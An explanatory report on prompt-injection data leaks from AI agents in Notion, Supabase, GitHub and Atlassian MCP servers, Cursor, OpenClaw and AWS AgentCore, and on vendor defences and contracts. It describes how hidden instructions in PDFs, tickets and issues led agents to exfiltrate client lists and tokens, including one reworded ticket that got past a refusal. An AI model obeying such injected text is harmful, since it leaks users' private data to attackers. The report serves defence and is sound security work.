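In September 2025, Notion released version 3.0, with agents that can draft documents and manage databases. The day after the release, Willison's *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* drew attention to a data leak that Abi Raghuram of the security company CodeIntegrity had reported.

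The hostile text came in a PDF made to look like a customer report, with instructions in white text on a white background. Notion's agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, followed them. It read a private list of clients and their revenue, built a web address containing the data, and passed the address to its web search tool. The tool accepted whole addresses as well as search terms, so it could send the data to a server the attacker chose. According to The Decoder (2025), hostile text could also arrive through connected services such as Gmail, GitHub and Jira.

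Permissions did not protect the client list, because the agent was allowed to read it. No rule limited which address the agent could then give to the search tool.

By 22 September, Notion had responded with improved defences against injection. Its current protections also restrict how data can leave. Notion says that agents need a user's approval for suspicious links, and that administrators can require permission before an agent visits websites. Notion's *Custom Agents security features*, as it stood in November 2026, sets out a more specific rule for custom agents, which members build for recurring jobs. If one of these agents generates an address that wasn't in the user's original prompt, the agent pauses and sends a notification so that someone can review it.

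The two descriptions differ in that deciding whether a link is suspicious takes judgement, while checking whether an address appeared in the prompt is a simple comparison, similar to the rule for Claude's web fetch tool. This comparison should catch the address in Raghuram's attack, because the agent put it together itself. Claude's tool refuses such an address outright, but Notion lets a person approve it.

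### Who controls Notion's agents

A member's ordinary Notion agent can see only what that member can see, but custom agents have their own permissions. Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions* warns that people who use a custom agent can retrieve information from pages they can't open. For example, if the finance team shares a budget agent with the whole company, everyone can ask it about any page the team has connected.

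Notion warns the member before this happens if the agent can access private pages, email, calendars, outside services, or all the pages shared with everyone in the workspace. The member can still go ahead.

| Set by | Controls |
|---|---|
| Notion | The pause before an address that wasn't in the prompt; warnings before sharing; stopping an agent when none of its editors can still open a connected resource |
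| Workspace administrators and owners | Who may create custom agents; which models they may use; whether agents need permission to visit websites; which kinds of connection are available |
| The member who builds or edits an agent | Which pages, databases and services it can reach; who may use it |
| The member who connected a service | Whether the agent can read more Slack channels, or reply as well as read |
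| The person who receives the notification | Whether the agent may open an unexpected address |

The rule about connected services limits what a careless colleague can do. Another editor can remove a Slack connection but can't widen it, and has to disconnect and reconnect the service to change its settings. People who can only view and use the agent can still read its instructions and see what it is connected to, so they have a chance to notice a bad configuration.

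Notion's *Security best practices for Agent connections* lists Notion Mail, Notion Calendar, Slack and external MCP servers as possible connections. Some of these can send data out, so the pause before unexpected web addresses covers only some of the ways data can leave. Notion seems to have held back some wider access itself. In its account of launching custom agents, it said it planned to reintroduce broader permissions that would need an administrator's approval.

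Members also affect a probabilistic safeguard, the model's resistance to prompt injection, when they choose a model. Notion warns that smaller models may be "more vulnerable to prompt injection" and suggests a larger one for sensitive or untrusted material. Smaller models are cheaper and faster, so a member trying to save money may weaken the agent's resistance without changing any security setting. An administrator can prevent this by restricting which models members can choose.

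### A standing list or a question each time

Trusted URLs protects a company only while somebody keeps the list accurate. An entry that was safe when an administrator added it can become dangerous if the domain expires or the service begins to host strangers' content. The entry then puts every agent and employee it covers at risk until someone removes it.

Notion has users approve unexpected addresses, so it has no list of outside domains to go out of date. A wrong approval exposes the data in that one request, and Notion prompts the user again for the next new address. Its weakness is that the user may be no more careful than the testers in Anthropic's study of coding approvals. Notion shows the address, but a long one full of encoded text may mean little to a salesperson.

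For data whose loss would do serious harm, a short, well-kept list of allowed domains is the safer choice, because an attacker can't get past it by repeating a request. Adversa AI recommends that Salesforce customers review their lists every quarter and remove expired and unused domains. An administrator should also check who now owns each remaining domain and whether outsiders can open accounts there. Salesforce has to do the same for the addresses it adds itself.

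## Connectors chosen by the customer: MCP servers, Cursor and OpenClaw

A customer can assemble the lethal trifecta from tools that each lack one of its three conditions, even if every supplier built its part correctly. MCP makes this easy because a compatible agent can use servers from any number of suppliers. Willison argues that vendors can close leaks in their own products but can't protect people who mix tools themselves. OpenAI's advice to add only trusted custom apps doesn't solve this problem.

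Some servers meet all three conditions alone. In 2025, researchers showed this for the servers that connect agents to Supabase, GitHub and Atlassian.

### A stranger's ticket in a Supabase database

Supabase supplies databases for web and mobile apps. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes an attack devised by researchers at General Analysis. An app keeps its customers' support tickets in a Supabase database, along with a private table of access tokens. A developer asks Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest tickets through Supabase's MCP server. An attacker has planted instructions in one ticket. Following those instructions, Cursor's agent reads the tokens and adds them to that ticket as a new message, where the attacker reads them.

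A rule about web addresses would not have stopped this theft, because the agent never contacts an outside site. It only writes to the database, and the customer's own app shows the result to the attacker.

Supabase databases can have row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each user may see. The agent in this scenario used an account exempt from those rules. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says the MCP server doesn't "bypass" row-level security, but concedes that a server may run with higher privileges, as this one did. Either way, the customer's rules did not restrict the agent. Supabase said in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

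### What read-only mode leaves open

Supabase's read-only mode runs every query as a database user that can't write. It also disables the server's other tools for making changes, such as those that create projects or deploy code. The agent can no longer add the tokens to the ticket, even if the model tries to follow the injected instructions. Willison describes this as removing one leg of the trifecta.

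That is true of the Supabase server alone, but the agent may have other tools. It could put the tokens in a web address or post them through another connector. Read-only mode therefore limits how the agent can send data out but doesn't prevent it. Supabase wrote that prompt injection remained its main concern even in this mode.

A development database filled with invented records would give stronger protection, because it would hold nothing worth stealing. Supabase tells customers never to connect the server to production data (the live data of a working app). Yet it acknowledges in its September 2025 post that many people who build apps by prompting an AI, the customers who most need this advice, have no separate development database.

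The defaults depend on which address the customer uses to connect. According to Supabase, the server's plain web address allows writing and gives access to every project in the account. Its dashboard and setup pages generate a longer address that turns on read-only mode and limits access to one project. The sample configuration on the server's GitHub page uses the plain address.

Supabase now hosts the server itself, which it did not do when it replied to General Analysis, and has released a second server meant to work within a customer's existing database permissions. In that reply, it said it planned access tokens with narrower permissions and a "production mode" that would lock down risky behaviour. In May 2026 its documentation still described narrower permissions as a future feature. The options it listed in July 2026 were the same three as the year before: read-only mode, a limit to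 one project, and a choice of tool groups.

The remaining safeguards are weaker. Supabase's server wraps query results in text telling the model not to obey instructions in them, a measure Supabase calls "not foolproof". Supabase also advises customers to approve each tool call by hand. Cursor withdrew its "Ask Every Time" setting for new users in May 2026, but they can get the same effect by using allowlist mode with an empty list.

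### GitHub's and Atlassian's servers

In the Supabase scenario, the attacker depended on the customer's app to display the stolen data. With GitHub's server, an attacker doesn't need such an app, because anyone can read what an agent posts in a public repository.

On 26 May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* disclosed an attack that works through the GitHub MCP server. An attacker files an issue, such as a bug report, in a developer's public repository. When the developer's agent reads the issue, instructions hidden in it can make the agent look in private repositories and publish what it finds. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, notes that this one server could read issues, access private repositories and submit pull requests (proposed code changes).

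According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers considered the vulnerability a fault of the architecture, not of the server's code. Developers could avoid it by checking each action, but the researchers suspected that many would choose to always allow actions.

GitHub has since added three protections:

| Protection | Added | What it restricts | Default |
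|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for credentials in calls that affect public repositories | August 2025 | What the agent can publish | On, but users can override a block |
| Lockdown mode | December 2025 | Whose text the agent reads in public repositories | Off |
| Hiding tools that a classic access token has no permission to use | January 2026 | Which actions the model sees as available | On |

GitHub (2025) introduced the credential scan partly as a defence against prompt injection. The scan looks for secrets such as keys and tokens, and GitHub says it also covers actions such as creating an issue. But Invariant's demonstration leaked private information about the user, which a scan for credentials would probably have missed.

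GitHub's lockdown mode would have blocked the demonstrated attack at the start. It shares a name with OpenAI's setting but works on a different leg of the trifecta. According to GitHub (2025), it shows the agent only text from people with push access (permission to change the repository's code). A request to read an outsider's issue returns an error. The rule is deterministic, so no one has to judge whether the text looks hostile. However, Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) quotes GitHub as saying that private repositories are unaffected, so text that a stranger gets into one can still reach the agent.

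The mode also prevents an agent from sorting bug reports from the public, which is a common reason to connect an agent. A project that needs this sorting can instead give the agent an access token that covers only the public repository. The agent could then read hostile reports without having any private code to leak.

The January change does less, because it hides only the tools that a classic token already lacks permission to use (GitHub, 2026). A classic token with wide permissions therefore still exposes a wide set of tools. For newer, fine-grained tokens, the server shows every tool, and GitHub's permission checks reject calls that the token doesn't allow.

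GitHub's server also has an optional read-only mode, which Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) describes. This stops the agent from posting through GitHub, but as with Supabase, the agent may still be able to send data out through the developer's other tools.

Cato Networks demonstrated a similar attack on Atlassian's MCP server in June 2025. Atlassian makes the issue tracker Jira, and its customers can let the public submit support tickets. In the demonstration, the attacker submitted a ticket and an employee asked an agent to handle it. The agent used the employee's access to collect internal information and posted it as a reply. The employee's permissions didn't prevent this because they covered both reading the information and answering the ticket. A company can prevent this attack by giving the agent an account that can't post to tickets outsiders can see.

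### Whether customers can follow Cursor's advice

Two months after the Invariant disclosure, Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* described an attack that did combine separate tools, with Jira as the entry point. In its example, a company automatically copies support emails into Jira from Zendesk, a customer service product, so anyone who emails support can put text in front of a developer's agent. In the test, Cursor met the other two conditions because it could read the developer's files and make web requests.

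Zenity ran the first test with Cursor set to act without approval. The model refused the first hostile ticket as a security risk, but followed a reworded one and leaked an access token from the project. Zenity says such data could be sent out through a web request or through a comment on the ticket, which Zendesk might pass back to the sender. In a second test, the agent found dummy cloud credentials outside the project folder. Cursor's External-File Protection was on but did not prevent the agent from reading files.

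Zenity reported the attack to Cursor on 27 June 2025. Cursor replied on 30 June that it was "a known issue". It recommended that users review each MCP server before installing it and "limit to those that access trusted content". It also suggested using a `.cursorignore` file to hide sensitive files from the agent. Zenity published the attack in August.

The advice in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* (Willison, 2025) amounts to keeping untrusted content away from the agent, which Willison calls "pretty difficult". Customers can and should review a server's code, because a malicious server could steal data without any injection. But a review would not have found a fault in the Jira connector, which correctly delivered a ticket containing hostile text.

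Keeping to trusted content is harder. The developer has to know who can write to each source, including people who reach it through another system. Jira may be internal when the developer approves the connector, but the support department may later link it to Zendesk, where customers can write. Applied strictly, the advice would also exclude email, public repositories and any database with fields that customers fill in. An organisation could instead connect the agent only to a Jira project that no outside system writes to, and check the project's links whenever they change.

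A supplier can make this advice workable, as GitHub does with its lockdown mode. GitHub has a record of who wrote each item, so it can filter by author. Without such a filter, customers have to rely on memory to do the same filtering themselves.

The ignore file is easier to set up, but Zenity describes it as a best-effort control that doesn't guarantee protection. It also helps only with files someone remembered to list. Snyk Labs (2025) proposes examining how untrusted input, sensitive data and possible actions connect across all of an agent's tools. This would have revealed the danger in Zenity's example, which a review of each server on its own would have missed.

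### Cursor's defaults in November 2026

SpaceX, which had bought Cursor, renamed it Grok Build at the end of November 2026. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product kept its agent harness, while *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes a rebuilt agent architecture. The defaults below come from Cursor's documentation in the week before the renaming, so existing customers should check that their settings carried over.

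Since May 2026, Cursor's recommended default has been Auto-review, which combines a sandbox with a classifier. Cursor's *Run Modes* sets out how it treats each kind of action:

| Action | Default treatment | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files outside the project | Allowed without approval | No restriction |
| Running an ordinary shell command | Runs in the sandbox | Fixed rule |
| Contacting a site from the sandbox | Listed domains only | Fixed rule |
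| Running a command that needs wider access | Classifier reviews it | Model's judgement |
| Using an MCP server or fetching a web page | Classifier reviews it, unless the user has already allowed that call | Model's judgement |

The sandbox doesn't cover either of the ways Zenity described to send data out. A comment on a ticket is an MCP call, and a page request can go through Cursor's fetch tool. The classifier checks both. The sandbox's fixed rule would apply only if the agent tried to send the data from a shell command. Even then, the agent could ask to run the command outside the sandbox, and the classifier would have to refuse that request to keep the data from leaving.

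Cursor runs the classifier on small models, currently Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with Claude Haiku as a fallback. Before deciding, the classifier can open files on the developer's machine, such as a script that a command would run. This makes it more likely than Claude Code's reviewer to find harmful code that an ordinary command would run, but an attacker who wrote the file can also include text aimed at the classifier.

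The list of permitted domains has nearly 100 entries, mostly sources of programming tools. It includes GitHub and cloud storage services run by Google and Cloudflare, where anyone can open an account. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* says the network rule checks only the domain in an address, so permitting the customer's storage also permits an attacker's on the same service. Developers can drop the built-in list and permit only domains they choose.

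A project can add domains through its own settings file, so someone who opens a stranger's project should read that file first. An administrator can prevent such additions with a team allowlist, which replaces the user's and the project's lists.

The gap Zenity found in file access still exists by default. In October 2026 Cursor added a setting that makes the agent ask before it reads anything outside the project, but individuals have to turn it on, though administrators on Enterprise plans can require it. Under the default, sandboxed commands can always read the folder where developers usually keep their server login keys.

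Unnecessary approval requests also give developers a reason to loosen the network rule. In *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a staff member explains that the agent requests general network access without access to the list of permitted domains. The developer may then get an approval request for a site that was already allowed. Choosing "Allow All" stops the requests but removes the limit on domains.

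A customer who wants fixed rules for connectors can choose the allowlist mode, which doesn't use the classifier and lets only listed actions run without approval. This works best with a short list of read-only calls. If the list includes posting Jira comments, the agent can post stolen data without anyone seeing it first.

Cursor's cloud agents run on their own machines and never ask for approval, so the network setting matters more for them. According to Cursor, users can limit these agents' network access to an allowlist, and administrators can set a default for the whole team.

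### OpenClaw, where the operator sets the rules

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant, created by Peter Steinberger, that people install on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. Within about two months it had more than 114,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of interest. The customer sets every leg of the trifecta, as on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud platform for building agents. Unlike AgentCore, OpenClaw has no company running the service.

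OpenClaw's *Security* describes the defaults as conservative, which is fair for contact with strangers. On an ordinary installation, only programs on the same computer can reach the gateway, the central program that connects the assistant to messaging apps. On most of those apps, a stranger who messages the assistant gets a pairing code, and the assistant doesn't process the message. The assistant answers in a group chat only if the operator has allowed that group.

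The defaults for what the assistant can do are much looser. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* states that "sandboxing is off by default" and that commands run on the host computer without approval. An assistant with the messaging tool can also send messages to other conversations and through other apps. The assistant can therefore access private data and send it out, which are two of the three parts of the trifecta.

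The pairing code restricts who can give orders to the assistant, but OpenClaw's page on prompt injection warns that web pages, emails and attachments can carry hostile instructions even if only the operator can message the assistant. In *OpenClaw at Work*, Kahadze tested this for Promptfoo, a company that makes security testing tools. A hostile web page got the assistant to read local documents and send unauthorised messages. The test used simulated email, text message and social media services, so it shows what the assistant would do with those tools but not how often such attacks succeed.

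OpenClaw calls the choice of model the "first and cheapest layer" of defence. It cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, which succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those rates understate the risk of theft, because an attack counted only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user. If the agent sent out a password and then told the user, the attack didn't count, even though the password had been stolen. OpenClaw also warns that attackers who adapt succeed much more often, and recommends fixed restrictions for anything the operator can't accept losing.

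OpenClaw's *Security trust model* makes the operator responsible for those restrictions. OpenClaw supports one operator, or one team whose members trust each other, for each gateway. Everyone who can message an assistant with tools shares its powers. The project treats running commands without approval as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", and it takes no action on reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login check or the sandbox. An operator who keeps the default settings and loses data to a hostile email would have no vulnerability to report under these terms.

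This position is harsh but more explicit than Cursor's "known issue" reply. It also makes sense for software whose developers can't see or change an installation. But many operators are individuals without security training, and they have to work out from several pages of documentation that conservative defaults for incoming messages don't limit what the assistant can do.

An operator can make the setup much safer. If the operator turns on the standard sandbox, programs inside it have no network access, which is stricter than Cursor's default. But the messaging connections stay in the gateway, so the operator also has to restrict the messaging tool. OpenClaw suggests having a separate agent without powerful tools read untrusted material and pass a summary to the main agent. This keeps hostile text away from the main agent's tools, provided the summary doesn't repeat hostile instructions.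 Agents on the same gateway can message each other by default, so the operator has to limit that too.

OpenClaw repairs its own fixed rules when they fail. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a list of settings that the model was not supposed to change. The list became incomplete as OpenClaw added settings, so a misled model with access to the gateway tool could alter how commands ran or where network traffic went. Version 2026.4.23 replaced it with a list of the only settings the model may change, so a new setting is now protected unless a developer adds it to the list. This repair protects only the operators who install the update, whereas Microsoft could repair Copilot on its own servers.

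## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: a platform where the customer sets every leg

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a set of services that companies use to build and run their own agents. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, made it generally available in October 2025. AWS supplies the machines an agent runs on, a browser, a code interpreter, storage for memories and a gateway to other tools. The customer decides what the agent reads, what it can do and whom it can contact, so the customer is responsible for restricting any part of the trifecta. AWS offers strong fixed rules for this, but most take effect only once the customer configures them.

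### Which duties AWS keeps

*Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies the "shared responsibility model" that AWS uses for all its services. AWS secures its own infrastructure (security "of" the cloud), and customers secure what they build there (security "in" the cloud).

AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* details how AWS and the customer divide responsibility for securing the service that hosts agents. AWS secures the hardware and the network, and patches the operating system. It runs each user's session in a separate microVM, a small virtual machine that it destroys when the session ends, so an agent can't reach another customer's work. The customer is responsible for the agent's code, permissions, network configuration and "prompt injection prevention".

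Microsoft repaired its own filters when a hostile email could mislead Copilot. On AgentCore, the customer is responsible for preventing the damage if a hostile email misleads an agent. This division is reasonable in one respect, because AWS doesn't know what each agent is for. An agent that books travel has to contact airlines, while one that checks payroll may not need to contact anyone.

Keeping sessions separate also depends partly on the customer. AgentCore doesn't check which user a session belongs to, so if the customer's application mixes up two session IDs, one user could receive answers drawn from another's data.

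### Roles and access to private data

An agent accesses a company's data on AWS through an execution role, a named set of permissions. Any program in the agent's microVM can obtain the role's credentials, so an attacker who gets the agent to run code can do whatever the role allows. A narrow role is the most dependable limit on what the attacker can steal.

AWS's setup tools create roles with broad permissions. The security company BeyondTrust found in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) that the default role from AWS's starter toolkit could read every file in the account's S3 storage and had full access to its DynamoDB databases and stored secrets. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that the role the toolkit creates automatically also exposed the stored conversations of other agents in the account.

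AWS says the permissions its command-line tool generates are for development and testing, and tells customers to write their own for production. The quickest way to set up an agent is therefore unsafe for real data unless someone remembers to replace those permissions before launch.

AgentCore can store the access keys for outside services such as Slack and GitHub so that they don't appear in the agent's code. The customer chooses whether the agent acts for a particular user or under its own account. AWS recommends identifying users by a signed token from the company's login system. The alternative accepts whatever user name the application supplies, so a badly written application could give one user another's access.

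On 1 December 2026 AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives each agent its own identity. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) quotes AWS's principle that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". AWS had not yet explained how these identities would relate to existing roles. If an agent's identity is layered on a broad role, the agent can still reach everything that role allows.

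### Network modes

For programs that an agent writes, the network mode of the code interpreter decides where data can go.

| Mode | What programs can reach |
|---|---|
| Public | Any site on the internet |
| Sandbox | Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service |
| VPC | Whatever the customer's private network allows |

A customer who creates an interpreter must choose one of these network settings, according to AWS's *CodeInterpreterNetworkConfiguration*. AWS also supplies a ready-made interpreter, which AWS's *Resource management* describes as having "the most restrictive options". Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, warns that someone following a tutorial might pick Public because it sounds reasonable, giving an agent that handles customers' emails full internet access.

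A VPC, or virtual private cloud, is a private network inside AWS that the customer controls. The interpreter, the browser and the runtime (the service that runs the agent's main program) can all connect to one. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* explains that, once connected, they have no internet access until the customer adds a route.

The browser needs a route to the internet to open public websites. If the customer puts the interpreter in the same part of the network, the programs it runs can use that route too, unless firewall rules block them. Even if the interpreter is restricted, the agent's main program may still be able to send data out from the runtime. An administrator can require every runtime in the company to use an approved VPC, so that no team can choose a looser network setup.

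### Name lookups that left the sandbox

AWS originally promised that Sandbox mode gave "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust found that programs in it could still look up outside domain names. A lookup can carry data to whoever runs the domain, as in the SalesBleed attack on Salesforce, and the reply can carry commands back. In its demonstration, BeyondTrust controlled the interpreter remotely and read test files of customer records and access keys because an overly broad role gave access to them.

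The repair took more than seven months:

- **1 September 2025:** BeyondTrust reported the flaw.
- **1 November:** AWS deployed a fix, which it later withdrew "due to other factors".
- **23 December:** AWS told BeyondTrust it would change its description of Sandbox mode instead of fixing the flaw.
- **16 March 2026:** BeyondTrust published its findings.
- **15 April:** AWS closed the route.

Unit 42 reported the same flaw separately in November 2025 and published its account on 7 April 2026.

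Until the April repair, AWS treated the lookups as intended behaviour, saying that its services were "operating as expected" and that Sandbox mode needed lookups to reach S3. It replaced the promise of isolation with "limited external network access". It advised customers who needed complete isolation to use VPC mode, and said they could add Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, an AWS service that filters lookups.

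AWS's explanation accounts for lookups of its own addresses, but not for lookups of outside domains. AWS described the behavior as intended, yet had given the flaw a high severity score of 7.5 out of 10. In its later repair, AWS was able to separate the two kinds of lookup. When Gebala tested Sandbox mode on 26 April, lookups of AWS names still worked, lookups of outside names failed, and programs could connect only to S3. Microsoft, by contrast, rated a similar flaw in Copilot's code interpreter critical and repaired it within weeks.

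Gebala also tested a VPC with no route to the internet and found that DNS lookups for outside domains still worked, because AWS's standard DNS service answers them. They stopped working only after Gebala added the DNS firewall with an allowlist. Gebala didn't try to send data out through these lookups, but it appeared possible. A customer who followed the old advice to move from Sandbox to VPC mode but skipped the firewall may therefore have a leak that Sandbox no longer has.

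AWS's automated check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, marks interpreters in Public or Sandbox mode as non-compliant. It tests only the network mode, so an interpreter in a VPC passes even without the firewall, which could hide the mistake.

AWS acknowledges in a sample design, *Network architecture*, that the firewall can't block a connection to a numerical IP address, because that connection needs no DNS lookup. The customer has to block such connections with network rules.

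Sandbox mode still permits S3, where any AWS customer can store files. Gebala suggests that a misled agent could copy data into an attacker's storage if its role allowed that, though this too is untested. Files leaked from Claude Cowork through a permitted service in much the same way. An AgentCore customer can prevent this by limiting the agent's role to the company's own storage.

### A refund rule that a deceived model can't change

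The gateway sits between an agent and its tools, and customers can attach policies to it that control which tool calls go through. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the feature's full release to 3 March 2026, almost five months after the platform's.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the model as "an untrusted actor", so AWS checks each tool request before other software carries it out. Once a customer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits. It also hides from the model any tools that the agent could never use.

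A short example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* allows only the user John to issue refunds, and only for less than $500. Suppose injected instructions in a customer's message lead the model to request a $5,000 refund. The gateway compares the amount with the limit and refuses the request. A more persuasive message would make no difference, because the gateway doesn't take the model's reasoning into account. The model also can't pass off another user's request as John's, because the gateway takes the user's name from a signed login token.

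The example also contains a small error. AWS describes the requirement as refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule covers only amounts below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

AWS checks policies for logical errors. It can do this because they are written in Cedar, a language simple enough for software to analyse mathematically. The analysis can find a policy that permits everything, or one that permits nothing because its conditions contradict each other. It can also show whether an edit loosened a rule. In one of AWS's examples, a company bars bulk discounts on limited-edition products, then narrows the bar to orders of more than 200. An order for 73 items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition looks stricter. The analysis probably wouldn't catch the $500 slip, since "less than 500" is a consistent rule.

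### What the gateway can't see

The model in the refund example could request $400 instead, and the gateway would allow it because it cannot check whether the customer is owed the money. Cedar policies also keep no record of earlier calls, so the gateway would allow ten refunds of $400 unless the refund tool itself tracks them.

The same limits apply to data theft. Suppose a company lets its agent email only addresses at three suppliers. The gateway can refuse an attacker's address, but the rule allows a message to a permitted supplier whether it contains a delivery date or the whole customer list. If one of those suppliers is the attacker, or an attacker controls one of its mailboxes, the rule won't stop the theft.

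Customers can add a classifier to examine the content. AWS offers one called Bedrock Guardrails, and EconoTimes' *Check Point Integrates AI Security Checks With Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* (2026) describes another from the security company Check Point. Check Point's classifier checks for injected instructions, personal information and unknown links. To use it, the customer has to buy a licence, register the service and write policies that call it. The selected content then goes to Check Point for inspection. If the check fails to run, the gateway blocks the call. The classifier can still fail to detect an attack or a customer list in the content.

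A policy also covers only the calls that pass through the gateway. If the agent's program can open a connection directly, it can avoid the policy, so the company needs network rules that make the gateway the only way out. AWS similarly warns that anyone who can send requests directly to the agent bypasses the controls on a gateway placed in front of it.

### Checking combinations of permissions

AWS Greenlight, released in preview on 1 December 2026, is meant to address some of these limits. Customers describe their rules in ordinary language, a language model drafts formal versions, and software uses mathematical logic to look for gaps and conflicts. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that these include combinations of access that could together allow an unintended action.

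The lethal trifecta is a combination of this kind. According to the analyst Frank Dickson, cited in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), Greenlight examines every order in which an agent could call its tools, and its rules can depend on what has already happened in a task. A company might therefore be able to let an agent read outside email or send messages, but forbid it to send anything after it has read private records. Meta's Agents Rule of Two similarly allows permissions to change during a session.

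*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports AWS's claim that automated reasoning can prove statements with complete certainty. Dickson cautions that such a proof is only as good as the rule and assumptions behind it. Greenlight assumes that tools' reports of their actions are accurate. Its permission check covers the gateway the customer names and doesn't rule out the agent reaching a different one. The logic can show whether a company's rules are consistent with each other, but the company still has to judge whether they are the right rules.

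Greenlight denies access to any tool or network destination that the customer has not approved. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst CBINEWS cites, wanted AWS to explain whether Greenlight would allow the action, block it or ask a person when an agent uses an approved tool in a way nobody anticipated.

### What is safe before the customer acts

| Control | Starting position | What the customer has to do |
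|---|---|---|
| Separation of sessions | On | Match each session to the right user |
| Execution role | Broad, if AWS's setup tools create it | Replace it with a narrow one |
| Ready-made code interpreter | AWS's most restrictive options | Test what it can reach |
| Custom code interpreter | No default mode | Avoid Public for untrusted content; with Sandbox, limit the role's access to S3 |
| Private network (VPC) | No internet route, but outside lookups work | Add a DNS firewall, and limit any route the browser needs |
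| Gateway policies | None until attached, then anything not permitted is blocked | Write and attach them, and close routes around the gateway |
| Content classifiers | Not applied until a policy calls them | Choose one and decide which calls it checks |

The customer should also confirm that the policy engine is in ENFORCE mode, in which AWS says it allows or denies the agent's operations.

Google Cloud's managed agents have a safer default, with no public internet access until a developer lists the permitted sites. On AgentCore, a developer can give a code interpreter access to every site by choosing Public.

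## What contracts, official guidance and law say about responsibility

When an agent leaks data in a way its settings allowed, the customer usually bears most of the loss. Under the vendors' standard contracts, customers are responsible for what their agents do and for the outside services they connect, and can recover only a limited sum from the vendor. Governments also direct much of their advice at the organisations that deploy agents. European data protection law divides responsibility more evenly, because a vendor that handles personal data for a customer has its own security duty.

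### What customers accept in the contract

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026, updated 13 November), customers decide what access and authority to give an agent. They are responsible for its actions and for any content it shares "on your behalf", and they must supervise it as closely as the task requires. The section covers "dots and related agentic features" but doesn't list the products, so a customer may need to ask whether it includes Codex or a workspace agent.

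The phrase "on your behalf" could matter in a dispute. If an agent follows a stranger's hidden instructions and sends the stranger a client list, the customer can argue that the agent was acting for the stranger. OpenAI could answer that the customer gave the agent the list and failed to supervise it.

OpenAI is firmer about connectors. Customers use apps at their "own risk", and by enabling one they "authorize and instruct" OpenAI to send it the relevant parts of their content. OpenAI takes no responsibility for the data once it reaches an app that OpenAI doesn't own. This disclaimer fits cases where the app's operator misuses the data, but it fits many prompt injection attacks less well, because a trustworthy app may deliver the hostile message while the data leaves by another route, such as a web address.

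Similarly, under Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, its contract for schools, third-party features are not part of the company's services, and it is "not responsible for them". Anthropic uses the same clause in its commercial terms for US government buyers. The clause doesn't cover Anthropic's own tools, such as web fetch. The consumer terms are broader, since they make individual users responsible for everything they submit and for all "Actions". An employee who does company work through a personal account may therefore have less favourable terms than the employer negotiated.

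Microsoft and Salesforce have long used similar standard terms. Microsoft makes customers responsible for securing the components they supply or control, and treats products from other publishers as a matter between the customer and the publisher. Salesforce disclaims responsibility if an outside application the customer enabled discloses the customer's data. Both companies generally limit their liability to about what the customer paid in the 12 months before the incident. Microsoft applies that limit to claims about customer data, but accepts unlimited liability for some other breaches of confidentiality. Large customers can negotiate different terms, so checking the standard terms is no substitute for checking the signed contract.

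OpenAI's liability limit is also tied to 12 months of spending, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary by a contract-tracking service. Neither side can claim indirect damages, which often include lost business. Suppose a company pays a vendor $60,000 a year, and a leak costs it $900,000 in investigations, notices and settlements. Under a 12-month limit, the company would bear at least $840,000 of that, even if it proved that the vendor had broken the contract.

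Customers have the least protection for products still in testing. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit the company's liability for a beta or preview service to the lesser of $1,000 and the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI offers beta services "as-is" and doesn't promise that content in them will be secure. Vendors often release agents as previews, as Anthropic did with Cowork, and customers connect real data to them. Some security controls are also previews, including Microsoft's rule against reading external email.

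In its service terms, OpenAI promises to cover business customers against some outside claims about intellectual property in the model's output, but not against claims from people whose details an agent has leaked. Even for intellectual property, the customer loses the cover if it "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. Leaving a default alone may not protect a customer under such a clause, because an optional safety feature that nobody turned on is one the customer did not use.

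An on-screen warning can shift less responsibility than it seems to. When an administrator enables an app in a healthcare workspace, OpenAI may ask them to click "I understand and accept these risks". Clicking doesn't change the contract under which OpenAI handles patient data or authorise the app to process that data, so the administrator may still have no right to use the app with patient records.

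### When a vendor calls a leak expected behaviour

The contract seldom settles whether a particular leak was a product fault. In practice, the vendor often decides this when a researcher reports the leak.

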